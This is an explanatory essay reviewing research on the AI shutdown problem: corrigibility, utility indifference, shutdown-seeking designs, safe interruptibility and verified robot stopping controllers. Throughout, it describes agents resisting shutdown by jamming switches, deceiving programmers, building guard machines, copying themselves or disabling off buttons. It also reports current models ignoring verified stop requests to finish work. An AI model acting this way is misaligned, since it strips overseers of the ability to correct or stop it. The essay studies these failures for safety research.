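# Shutdown procedures for AI agents that must do more than stop

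## The shutdown problem and what it leaves undefined

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. It may write and run code, place orders or drive machinery. Anyone who deploys one will want an off switch, which often needs little thought. A chess program, for example, harms nobody if it stops in the middle of a game. Carey and Everitt (2023) describe two harder cases in *Human Control*. Switching off an agent in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off an agent that has passed its work to other agents may achieve nothing, because the work goes on without it. The designers of such agents have to decide what should happen between the stop order and the moment the agent is off.

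Researchers have studied off switches for AI since at least 2010, mostly as the shutdown problem: how to build a capable agent that lets people turn it off. They have looked mainly at how the agent behaves before anyone uses the switch. They usually make an assumption about what it should do afterwards instead of studying the question.

### Why an agent might resist

The worry behind the shutdown problem comes from a simple model of choice. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the number for each outcome an action could have by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total.

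Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring its owner a cup of coffee, so an outcome with coffee scores 1 and an outcome without it scores 0. The robot sees a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and otherwise expects to succeed, so leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8. It could also pause to jam the switch, at a 5% risk of spilling the coffee. Jamming the switch is worth 0.95, so the robot does it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a line from co-author Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and stresses that the robot needs no built-in survival instinct to behave this way.

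Writing a shutdown routine into the robot's code may not help. If the robot can edit its own code and its utility function still counts only coffee, deleting the routine raises its expected score. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, concludes that the goal itself has to change so that shutting down is the agent's best-scoring option once someone has pressed the button.

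Researchers disagree about how likely such resistance is. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals, and that survival can help with one of them without helping with all of them taken together. A robot that also gives weight to its owner's wishes may lose more by jamming the switch than by failing to deliver coffee. Predicting resistance therefore requires further assumptions about what else the agent values and how much. This seems right as a criticism of a forecast, but it is less comforting to a designer, who wants a switch because the agent's goals may have come out wrong. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models verifiable stop requests in mid-task. They found non-compliance in 0.8% to 3.6% of responses, depending on the set of tasks, and some agents cited unfinished work even after verifying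 the request.

### The 2015 model

The standard formal statement comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. Their co-authors were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, and "corrigible" is their word for a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They strip the situation down to three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action.
2. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
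3. The agent takes a second and final action.

The agent has a probability for each observation given each first action. The problem arises here because the first action can change how likely it is that the button will be pressed. The agent reasons backwards, working out the best final action for each combination of first action and observation. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will then take the best final action.

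Two utility functions go into the model. The normal utility function, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not trust it, which is why there is a button. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five conditions, or desiderata. In plain words:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
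2. The agent has no incentive to keep people from pressing the button.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent builds subagents (other agents or automated processes) and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In every other respect the agent pursues U_N.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, still uses a paraphrase of the list as the target. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, condenses it to say that the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

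The obvious way to combine the functions is to score outcomes by U_N if no one presses the button and by U_S if someone does. This fails, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent's project is worth 10 under U_N, a completed shutdown is worth 2 under U_S, and the chance of a press is 50%. Behaving normally is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Suppose also that the agent can deceive the programmers, which lowers the project's value by 1 but reduces the chance of a press to 10%. Deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent deceives them.

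Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 reverses the incentive. Normal behaviour is now worth 15, while an action that lowers the project's value by 1 but raises the chance of a press to 90% is worth 18.9. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it. With the reward at exactly 10, the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. Utility indifference is a correction that aims to keep a pressed and an unpressed button worth the same to the agent as circumstances change, but it has problems of its own. Soares and colleagues do not find a function that meets all five conditions.

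### Two problems under one name

In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) divides the problem into two tasks. The first is to find a utility function that really means "Suspend yourself safely to disk", that is, save your state and stop running. The second is to build an agent that switches to this utility function when someone presses the shutdown button, without wanting to press the button or block it. Arbital calls this second task the switch problem, and it assumes that a satisfactory shutdown utility function is already available.

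Most of the 2015 desiderata concern the switch problem, but the first and fourth depend heavily on the words "shuts down", which the model does not define. In its simplest version, the programmers have already marked certain final actions as shutdowns. U_S assigns one value to every action on that list and a lower value to all others. The mathematics requires no further definition of shutdown and would work equally well with a poorly chosen list.

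A two-valued U_S also treats everything that counts as a shutdown as equally good. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a plain-language explanation of the 2015 paper, gives the example of an AI that coordinates drones in flight. The AI could land the drones before switching off, or switch off and let them fall. If both count as shutdowns, a two-valued U_S gives them the same score. Soares and colleagues drop this simplification later in the 2015 paper and allow any U_S, including one that depends on the first action, since an agent's own hardware can shut down while a successor it built keeps running. They still have to assume that someone supplies the function. In a footnote, they call this assumption "unrealistic" and describe safe shutdown as a difficult problem in its own right.

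Much of the later theory makes the same assumption, usually without stating it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that is unsure what its human wants and so can treat a press of the off switch as evidence against its plan. Switching off is a single move in their game, with a utility of zero. In Thornley's model, a press leads to a state where the agent "shuts down immediately", and that branch ends. Nayebi uses an OFF action that leads directly to an empty state with zero reward from then on. The more recent *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. Like the earlier work, it aims to stop agents resisting shutdown.

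These simplifications are fair for the switch problem. Whether an agent tampers with its shutdown button depends on how it values what happens if the button is pressed and what happens if it isn't, and a theorist can represent everything that follows a press with a single number. But this makes "off" look like a state the agent can reach in one step from any other.

Carey and Everitt go further than most. In their model, an agent counts as shut down only when any subagents are also off. They also ask that the agent be "cautious", meaning that people could shut it down at any time and expect to end up no worse than a neutral baseline. Without that condition, an agent could protect itself by becoming indispensable, because nobody would press a button that blacks out a city. The condition sets how good the result of a shutdown must be, but not what the agent has to do to achieve it. Carey and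 Everitt note that the definition of shutdown has had only limited attention. Their own one-sentence sketch is that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

### The building site

Soares and colleagues return to U_S at the end of their paper. In their easy case, an agent that runs on a single computer and has barely affected the outside world can save itself to disk and turn off the power. They then consider an agent that has started constructing a building. They leave open whether it should stop controlling its heavy machinery as soon as the signal arrives, which might endanger people nearby, or take down everything it has started to build, which would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days.

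The construction site is a good test for any account of shutdown. An agent runs the work through control software that it wrote itself, an arrangement Soares and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper. Someone presses the shutdown button while a crane has a steel beam on its hook, a half-built wall leans on temporary props, and more steel is on order.

Stopping at once is quick and requires nothing more from an agent that people may have just stopped trusting. But it leaves the beam in the air and the props unchecked. The crane and the supplier might also continue, since the crane has its own controller and the supplier has its own instructions.

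Demolishing the building comes closest to restoring what was there before, but it is also the most work. Demolition is dangerous and takes days, and it would be done by the agent that somebody wanted to switch off. Soares and colleagues worry in particular about any policy that has an agent dispose of dangerous materials. They think such a policy is open to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, where a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that defeats the purpose.

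They do not list a middle course, in which the agent would lower the beam, brace the wall, park the machines, cancel the steel and tell the human crew where things stand. That might take an hour. Many people would choose it, at least if they had pressed the button because the money had run out. If they had pressed it because the agent was falsifying its load calculations, they might not want it controlling the crane for another minute. The button in the 2015 model transmits only the fact that someone pressed it, not the reason. Thorstad ties his definition of the shutdown problem to particular circumstances because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances.

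### Halt, wind-down and abort

A halt ends the agent's activity immediately. A wind-down is whatever the agent does between the stop order and the moment it is off, which can be as small a job as lowering the beam or as large as the days of demolition. A wind-down may aim for a safe state, in which the site will do no harm if people leave it with no further control. It may also aim to undo the agent's work or hand it to somebody else.

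An abort is a wind-down meant to end the plans in progress while adding as little as possible to their effect on the world. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* distinguishes a plain shutdown utility function from an abort utility function. The plain version should give a capable agent the goal "just switch yourself off and do nothing else". The abort version should also reward safely ending everything the agent had set going, after which the agent might suspend itself with its log files intact. The entry recommends working on the plain version first because the abort version is harder, though even the plain version has proved surprisingly difficult to write down.

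The difference matters most when the agent has started things that run without it. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is told to paint a car pink and starts by building self-replicating nanomachines. An ordinary shutdown button turns off the AI, but the nanomachines may keep going. An AI with an abort button would have designed them from the start so that one instruction makes them and all their copies destroy themselves. Yudkowsky's test is that the half-finished plan and the abort should together have very little net effect, and that the abort should require as little further action as possible.

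By that test, taking down the building over several days is hardly an abort, because it requires a great deal of further action, with its own noise, risk and waste, even though it might leave a clear plot of land. An abortable building would need precautions from the first day, such as frames that can be unbolted, props that hold without power, and cranes that set down their loads if they lose contact with the agent. LessWrong's *shutdown problem*, a fuller copy of Yudkowsky's entry, lists among the harder versions of the problem an agent that designs its plans so that it can safely abort them. The building company would pay for those precautions every day, including days when nobody presses the button.

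## Why "switch off and do nothing" is hard to specify

A building site is a hard case because so much is already under way there. But even for an agent that runs on one computer, has started nothing else and only has to switch itself off, nobody had a utility function for "do nothing" when Yudkowsky gave the Stanford talk that MIRI's *AI Alignment* is based on. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he, Soares and Fallenstein worked.) The simplest candidates for U_S show the problem.

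### Three simple scoring rules

Giving every outcome the same score, so that the agent has nothing to gain by acting, would not reliably make it do nothing, because every action would tie for the highest expected utility. What the agent does would then depend on how its program breaks ties, or on what its other parts were already doing. Arbital describes the AI's internal systems carrying on "under their own inertia", with results that might well be coherent and harmful. For example, an agent in the middle of a job might finish it. U_S therefore has to rank harmless behaviour above all other behaviour.

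The next candidate utility function gives 1 point if the agent goes off and stays off, and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that powering off at once gives a 0.999 chance of staying off. The remaining 0.001 covers accidents such as a technician restarting the wrong computer. The agent could first build a guard machine that cuts the power if the computer ever comes back on, which would raise the chance to 0.9999. That plan has the higher expected utility, so the agent builds the guard.

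The gain is only 0.0009, but the function subtracts nothing for the materials, the delay, or what the guard might do to a person who reaches for the plug. Scoring a successful shutdown at 1,000 points instead of 1 multiplies both totals by 1,000 and doesn't change the choice. The agent also has no reason to stop at one guard if a second would add another 0.00005. Arbital's extreme version is a subagent that takes over all the matter in the universe to make sure the AI never comes back on.

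The same thing happens with other goals that sound modest. In the talk, Yudkowsky imagines a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot keeps pouring because the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1, and it builds more robots in case something happens to the first. Similarly, Soares and colleagues note that an agent that must preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs" could use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it would shut down if asked.

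A guard can also be simple. For a software agent, it could be a short program on another server that kills the agent's process whenever it restarts. The owners would discover it when they had fixed the fault and tried to turn the agent back on. They could require only that the agent be off for a moment, but an agent that switches off for a second and then restarts itself would fully meet that requirement. Requiring an hour off is better, though a guard can also make the agent more likely to stay off for an hour.

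A third candidate rule is meant to remove the incentive to overdo things. It gives 1 point to any plan with at least a 0.99 chance of staying off, and 0 to every other plan. An immediate power-off qualifies, and adding a guard earns nothing more. But the guard plan also qualifies, so the problem of equal scores returns over a smaller set of plans, and the rule does not select the harmless one. Raising the threshold to 0.99999 makes matters worse, because neither plan qualifies and the agent has to look for something more elaborate than a single guard. The designer could break ties in favour of the plan that disturbs the world least, but that requires a measure of disturbance, which researchers working on impact measures are trying to develop.

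### Yudkowsky's two tests

Arbital sets two requirements for a proper shutdown utility function. One rules out trivial examples such as a rock, which switches itself off and does nothing else but teaches us nothing. The function must produce this behaviour in a generally capable agent that would make paperclips if its utility function counted paperclips instead. Since such an agent is able to do other things, its harmlessness has to come from the function.

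The other requirement is that the function be "omni-safe", meaning the agent should shut down safely even if every possible outcome is available to it as a single action. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* argues that if an agent's code would do harm when the agent suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly, the designer should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the situation. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA engineers who find that an alignment of four planets would crash their software and blow up a rocket. They would fix the software even if the next such alignment were a century away.

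Under the one-point rule, an agent that can reach only its own power switch will press it, so the rule can look fine. But if the same agent could choose from every possible outcome, it would pick the one that makes a restart least likely. A world without electricity or people would rank at or near the top. The threshold rule ranks that world equal to an ordinary one in which the computer sits switched off in a cupboard, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the harmless outcome.

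A commenter on the omnipotence page doubts that the test is worthwhile. Real systems have many parts, and the commenter does not expect one part to become vastly more powerful than the others without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky replies that a good design would detect such a gap and then limit the stronger part or suspend the system to disk. This is fair engineering advice, but the second option requires a safe way to suspend the system, which is what a shutdown utility function is meant to provide.

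The second test is much stricter than necessary for an agent with a short list of tools, and a designer might not worry about a function that goes wrong only in an agent that can end civilisation. But the test does show whether the safety comes from U_S or from the agent's limits. If it comes from the limits, somebody has to check that they still hold each time the agent gets a new tool or a better model.

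### Shutdown as an action

Perhaps "off" should not be a goal at all. A reader's comment under Arbital's entry calls it more obvious to give the system a shutdown action. The system would do its maximising in an inner loop, and a shutdown instruction would override that loop and run a routine that cuts the power. Ordinary software works much like this, since an operating system can kill a program without first giving it a goal of stopping.

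The reader sees that the maximiser, like the coffee robot, must be willing to leave the override alone. One way to ensure this is to give it a shutdown utility function, but that returns the designer to the original problem. The reader then combines the two ideas in a utility function that is satisfied when the chance that the routine runs exceeds 99.999%. This drops the demand that the agent stay off for ever, so guarding against restarts gains the agent nothing. But the reader adds that an AI that resists correction might get around this by copying itself. The routine would run and this computer would shut down, which fully meets the objective, while the copy kept running elsewhere.

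Concrete instructions seem to help with current models. Thorstad reports that a DeepMind team eliminated shutdown resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. This is good evidence that some apparent resistance comes from unclear requests, but weaker evidence about an agent that understands the request and has something to gain from a copy of itself. Interruption policies extend the idea of a routine by replacing the agent's own choices with set behaviour.

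### The case that shutdown is easy to define

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) take nearly the opposite view and propose building AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. To get useful work out of such an AI, its designers put obstacles between it and shutdown. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code, and offer the AI access once it has completed enough tasks. If the AI ever learns to crack the code, it opens the safe and switches itself off, which alerts the designers to the dangerous skill.

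The proposal depends on people being able to state shutdown as a goal. Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to state than alternatives such as promoting human flourishing. They suggest defining it as the AI's use of computing power falling below some threshold. They also think it is easier to train for, since a developer can put a shutdown button in the training environment and reward the AI for pressing it.

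Goldstein and Robinson call the guard-machine problem entrenchment. They say it arises when an agent maximises expected utility, never gives a possible event a probability of zero, and cares only about having at least reached its goal. Such an agent, if it has to make a thousand paperclips, will go on counting them or making spares long after it has a thousand. They think shutdown is different, because an AI that has succeeded in switching off can no longer do anything. Any entrenchment has to come before the attempt, and delay is risky because people might notice and block it, so the AI would do better to make a reasonable attempt at once. They also argue, following Descartes, that a thinking agent can be certain that it exists, so it cannot wrongly believe that it has already shut down.

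These arguments don't rule out the guard machine. The agent builds it before switching off, a case Goldstein and Robinson leave open. Their point about delay works best when people want to keep the AI working, but after a stop order, people want the agent off. If they catch it building a guard and cut the power, the agent still gets the 0.999 it would have had anyway, so it loses nothing by trying. The argument from Descartes settles whether the agent is off now, but the agent builds the guard in case someone tries to switch it on next year.

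Changing how long the shutdown must last replaces one problem with another. Goldstein and Robinson say that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off. They expect less of this from an AI that seeks permanent shutdown. Commenters on the draft they posted to the forum LessWrong expected more, because an AI that never wants to run again would see everyone who could revive it as a risk. One commenter imagined it starting a nuclear war so that nobody would be left to revive it.

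### What counts as the agent

The computing-power definition also needs to specify whose computing power it means. The writer Gwern raised this problem in a comment on the draft, using the example of AutoGPT, a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a language model. Each call ends as soon as the model has predicted a piece of text, so in one sense the model shuts off constantly. Shutting down "itself" could also mean stopping the program that makes the calls, or erasing every stored copy of the model. If the model belongs to a company that rents out access, the agent may be unable to erase it. The definition must also specify whether shutdown covers compressed and retrained versions of the model, and any new model that the agent has trained.

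Goldstein and Robinson replied that, for agents with a running memory, "off" could mean that nothing new enters the memory. They also expected any AI with human-level general intelligence to have some idea of what counts as itself. Gwern answered that such an agent could store the same text elsewhere and carry on. It could also still break into other computers and upload itself while its memory was frozen. A strict definition of identity fails because a slightly altered model is a different mathematical function, so the agent could shut down and leave all its variants running. A looser definition might cover any program that would cause harm if left on, but an AI that can apply that definition can already recognise harm, so it is hard to see what the shutdown goal adds.

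Gwern seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. A narrow definition of "itself" leaves copies running, but Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a broad one is dangerous too, because an AI that regards all its copies and similar versions as itself might try to destroy the whole world to be sure that all of them are off. They are more hopeful about successors. An AI that builds another AI faces the same worries about control as a human developer, they argue, so it would probably give its successor a shutdown goal too. Gwern answered that an AI rewarded only for its own shutdown has no reason to care what a different AI does.

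Designers must also choose whether to reward the button press or the shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI trained on a button may come to care about the button itself. Such an AI would disconnect the button so that it could press it and keep running. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which an agent gets reward for steps towards shutdown and stays on to collect more. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) warns that an AI with the goal of pressing the button may find a way to press it and stay running, while one with the goal of being off may achieve that by blowing up the world. He suggests giving the AI the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

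An AI designed to shut itself down could still do a good deal before it presses the button. Conitzer wants it to shut down "gracefully and quickly", without influencing the world much, but accepts that this is hard to define precisely. He therefore also places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that cut a program off from other systems. The inner sandbox is weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it, and a simple, fast shutdown button sits just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. With luck, this makes the AI's easiest way to switch off a harmless one, without anyone having to define "harmless".

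Conitzer finds that a proof of safety would require four assumptions: (1) for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to open the inner sandbox; (2) people test an AI at a level between the two; (3) that AI immediately gets out and presses the button; and (4) people then stop building stronger ones. He calls these assumptions "rather strong". The third assumes that the AI will do nothing else before pressing the button, which is most of what a good U_S would have to guarantee. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) also takes harmlessness as given. Its mathematics allows only harmless shutdowns to be counted as "safe" states, but someone else has to specify which shutdowns are harmless.

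An AI that wants to be off also raises the worry of Soares and colleagues that it might deliberately cause harm so that people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson answer that designers could respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI running with too little computing power to do much. Shutdown is surely easier to define than human flourishing, the goal they compare it with, but it may still be too hard to specify safely.

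### A formal model of an agent's death

Goldstein and Robinson suggest addressing the problem of the AI that cares about its shutdown button by building the shutdown goal more deeply into how the agent learns. They cite *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), which defines an agent's death mathematically. The paper is about AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run AIXI itself. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward.

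AIXI's model of the world gives a probability to each percept that might come next. Unusually, these probabilities can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues read the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action just taken, and ν(e | h, a) is the probability of the percept e. The sum runs over all possible percepts. If two percepts are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the chance that no percept arrives. The agent chooses each action in response to a percept, so without one it never acts again.

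Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, being switched off (death) is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave and receiving zero reward for ever. If living brings a reward of 0.5 at every step, the agent avoids death, which is worth 0. If 1 is then subtracted from every reward, living brings −0.5 a step while death stays at 0, so the agent takes any action that leads to certain immediate death. In most models of this kind, the subtraction would change nothing, because every option would lose the same amount. Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so.

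In this model, a learning agent may also badly misjudge its own risk. Suppose AIXI faces a 10% chance of death at each step and compares this world with an otherwise identical safe one. Each step it survives multiplies the odds it gives the dangerous world by 0.9, and it can never observe its own death, the one event that would correct them. After 50 steps, those odds have fallen to about half a per cent of their starting value, although the chance of death at each step is still 10%.

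Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since questioned this interpretation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the missing probability could equally represent ignorance, since some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1 and a risky action pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the sequence, with later rewards counting for less. If the end of the sequence means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 and always taking the safe one is worth 1. If it only means that the agent does not know what follows, a cautious agent assumes the lowest possible reward, which is 1 and not 0. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it over the safe one.

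Even on the original reading, the definition of death covers only the agent's percepts and actions. The agent is dead when both end for good, whatever is still running outside. Every immediate death has the same value of zero, whether the agent cuts its own power or blows up the building. An agent that someone switches off and restarts a year later has not died, because its next percept was only delayed. If its rewards are negative, a restart would leave it worse off than death, so it has a reason to build the guard machine. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and they leave open how to design a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself.

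## Shutdown as a fixed routine

Designers can specify in advance what the agent will do after a stop order, instead of giving it a goal for shutdown. The routine may be a single command that cuts the power, or a long list of steps for parking cranes and propping up walls. The agent doesn't choose the steps, so designers don't need a utility function that ranks them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) worked out the mathematics of this approach for agents that learn by trial and error in *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

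Such agents use reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learn to favour actions that lead to more reward. An agent picks its next action using a rule called its policy, which gives each possible action a probability based on what has happened so far.

### Overriding the agent's policy

Orseau and Armstrong build an interruption from three components:

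1. The initiation function, I, takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when an operator sends a signal by remote control, or when a robot detects that it is at the edge of a cliff.
2. The bound, θ, is also between 0 and 1. It limits the probability of an interruption, which at any step is θ × I.
3. The interruption policy, π_INT, is the routine itself. It might make the robot back away from the cliff or stop moving.

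During an interruption the interruption policy picks the action, and at all other times the agent's own policy, π, does. The probability of an action a after a history h is therefore a mixture of the two:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

Suppose θ is 0.9 and someone has pressed the button, so I is 1. The routine always brakes, while the agent's own policy would brake 20% of the time. The robot then brakes with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Both θ and I are part of the agent and describe how it responds to the button, not how often people press it.

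A bound below 1 means that the button sometimes fails, but Orseau and Armstrong need it because their agent is still learning. If the routine always stopped a robot at a certain doorway, the robot would never find out what lies beyond it. They therefore let θ rise towards 1 as the agent gains experience. One of their schedules sets θ to 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c equal to 1, θ is only 0.93 after a million steps.

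The formula makes a fresh draw at every step, so a robot that misses the signal once will probably obey it a moment later. But with θ at 0.93, a 60-step routine has only about a 1% chance of finishing without the agent's own policy taking over at least once. Designers can avoid this by setting θ to 1 after training, as Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) do in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, a study of drones.

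### Why an agent may learn to avoid interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong's main example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, although its owners still care more about getting the boxes in.

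The problem is that the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its task, just as it treats the rain. Orseau and Armstrong's first step is to override the robot's actions instead of changing its surroundings, so that the robot itself seems to have chosen a different policy. But this solves only half of the problem, as a smaller example shows.

An agent starts in a place where it can stay and earn a reward of 0.9 at every step. It can also move to a second place, earning 1 for the move and 1 for its best action there. Interruptions happen only there, and an interrupted step earns a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.5, so each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's.

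- With no interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2.
- Suppose the chance of an interruption in the second place is 50%. The first step still pays 1. The second pays 0.5 on average and counts half, which adds 0.25. Even full rewards from then on add only 0.5, so the total is at most 1.75.
- Staying in the first place is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, which adds up to 1.8.

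An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore never go to the second place, so its operators will never get to interrupt it. If it could disable the button with little loss, it would have a similar reason to do that.

Whether an agent learns this depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, keep a table of the expected total discounted reward for each action in each situation. With a discount factor of 0.5, they update the table after every step by moving the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus half the value of the new situation. Q-learning takes that value from the highest estimate among the actions available there, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next, even if the routine forces that action.

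In the example, Q-learning values the second place at 2, because an interruption doesn't change the value of the best action there. Moving there is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, compared with 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for staying one more step, so the agent moves. Sarsa includes the interruptions in its average and values the second place at 1.5 or less. Moving there is then worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, updates its values using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. This gives the same result as Q-learning in the long run.

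*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction on a small grid. The path to the goal crossed a cell where the agent had a 50% chance of getting stuck for the rest of the episode, but the agent could remove this risk by taking a detour over a button. A2C, which learns from its own behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to use the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on a small change to its code, which made it learn from the move the interruption had forced instead of the one it had proposed.

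The same kind of indifference can be harmful when something other than an operator changes an agent's actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to anything that changes them, including damage to the agent. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa much like Safe Sarsa left the off switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, and so did an evolution strategy, which searches for whole policies that earn more reward. In a second test, the agents could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of their later moves random. The agents that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that had disabled the switch avoided it. The algorithm treats an operator's override and the effects of whisky as the same kind of event unless the designer models them differently.

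A guarantee that holds for one agent may also fail when several learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but he is afraid to do so when Bob's car is close behind. Because Adam's braking slows both cars, Bob's car learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from braking even though he can still take control. One remedy is for the agents to exclude interrupted steps from their learning, which requires them to detect each other's interruptions.

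### Any routine, good or bad

Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, there is a schedule that raises θ to 1 while the agent's own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

Because the theorem covers "any interruption policy", a designer can use a routine that does more than halt the agent, such as the hour of work that makes the building site safe. The theorem would also hold for a routine that dropped the beam on the crew, because it concerns what the agent learns to do when nobody is interrupting it, not the results of the routine.

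The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. That assumption fails if a wall collapses. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in deterministic environments, but that agent, like AIXI, is impossible to build.

MIRI presents safe interruptibility as a companion to utility indifference, which aims to make an agent indifferent to changes in its goals. Safe interruptibility aims to make the agent indifferent to changes in its behaviour, by having it act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, even after a thousand interruptions. Such an agent has no reason to tamper with the button, but it also has no reason to prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of an agent that knows it will be interrupted at 2 a.m. every night. Its owners would want it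 to get its work in order first, which Orseau and Armstrong think may need "a completely different solution".

### Keeping a verified stop ready

Engineers who build robots have to know whether a shutdown routine will work from the robot's current state. A humanoid robot falls over if someone cuts its power, so its emergency stop has to run a controller that keeps it balanced. A robot arm also takes time to brake, and someone may reach into its path before it stops. One solution is a backup controller, which lets the robot move only while it has a stopping manoeuvre that it has already checked.

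*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes such a controller for robot arms. It repeats three steps:

1. It takes the next short piece of the motion that the agent wants to make and adds a full braking manoeuvre to the end.
2. It calculates every place that the arm and the person's body could occupy until the arm has stopped.
3. If the two never overlap, the arm makes the short motion. If they might, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last check that succeeded.

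The argument for safety is by induction. The arm starts in a state from which it can stop safely. It moves to a new state only after the controller has found a safe stop from there, and if the controller can't find one, the arm can still use the previous one. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same argument for self-driving cars.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) describes a backup controller for a robot arm run by learned policies, which offer no safety guarantees. The controller repeats its check 1,000 times a second and slows or stops the arm without taking it off its intended path. The arm performed three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took others from the same table, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a forkful of food into a mouth. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with the mouth cut out.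 For sorting, the arm had to stop completely before any possible contact. The other two tasks allowed contact below a set impact energy.

Without the backup controller, the arm broke these limits in 56% of time steps and at least once in every run. With it, the arm never broke them, and the success rate was 80%, compared with 79% without it. Keeping the arm on its path seems to help. A different kind of safety filter, which steers the arm away from people, succeeded in only 43% of sorting runs, compared with 80% for the backup controller, because it often pushed the arm into positions unlike those in its training data.

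This gives much stronger evidence for a routine than a proof of safe interruptibility does, because the controller checks where the routine leads before it lets the arm move. On the building site, the agent could lift a beam only while the crane had a verified way to set it down. This requirement restricts the agent's work even when nobody presses the shutdown button.

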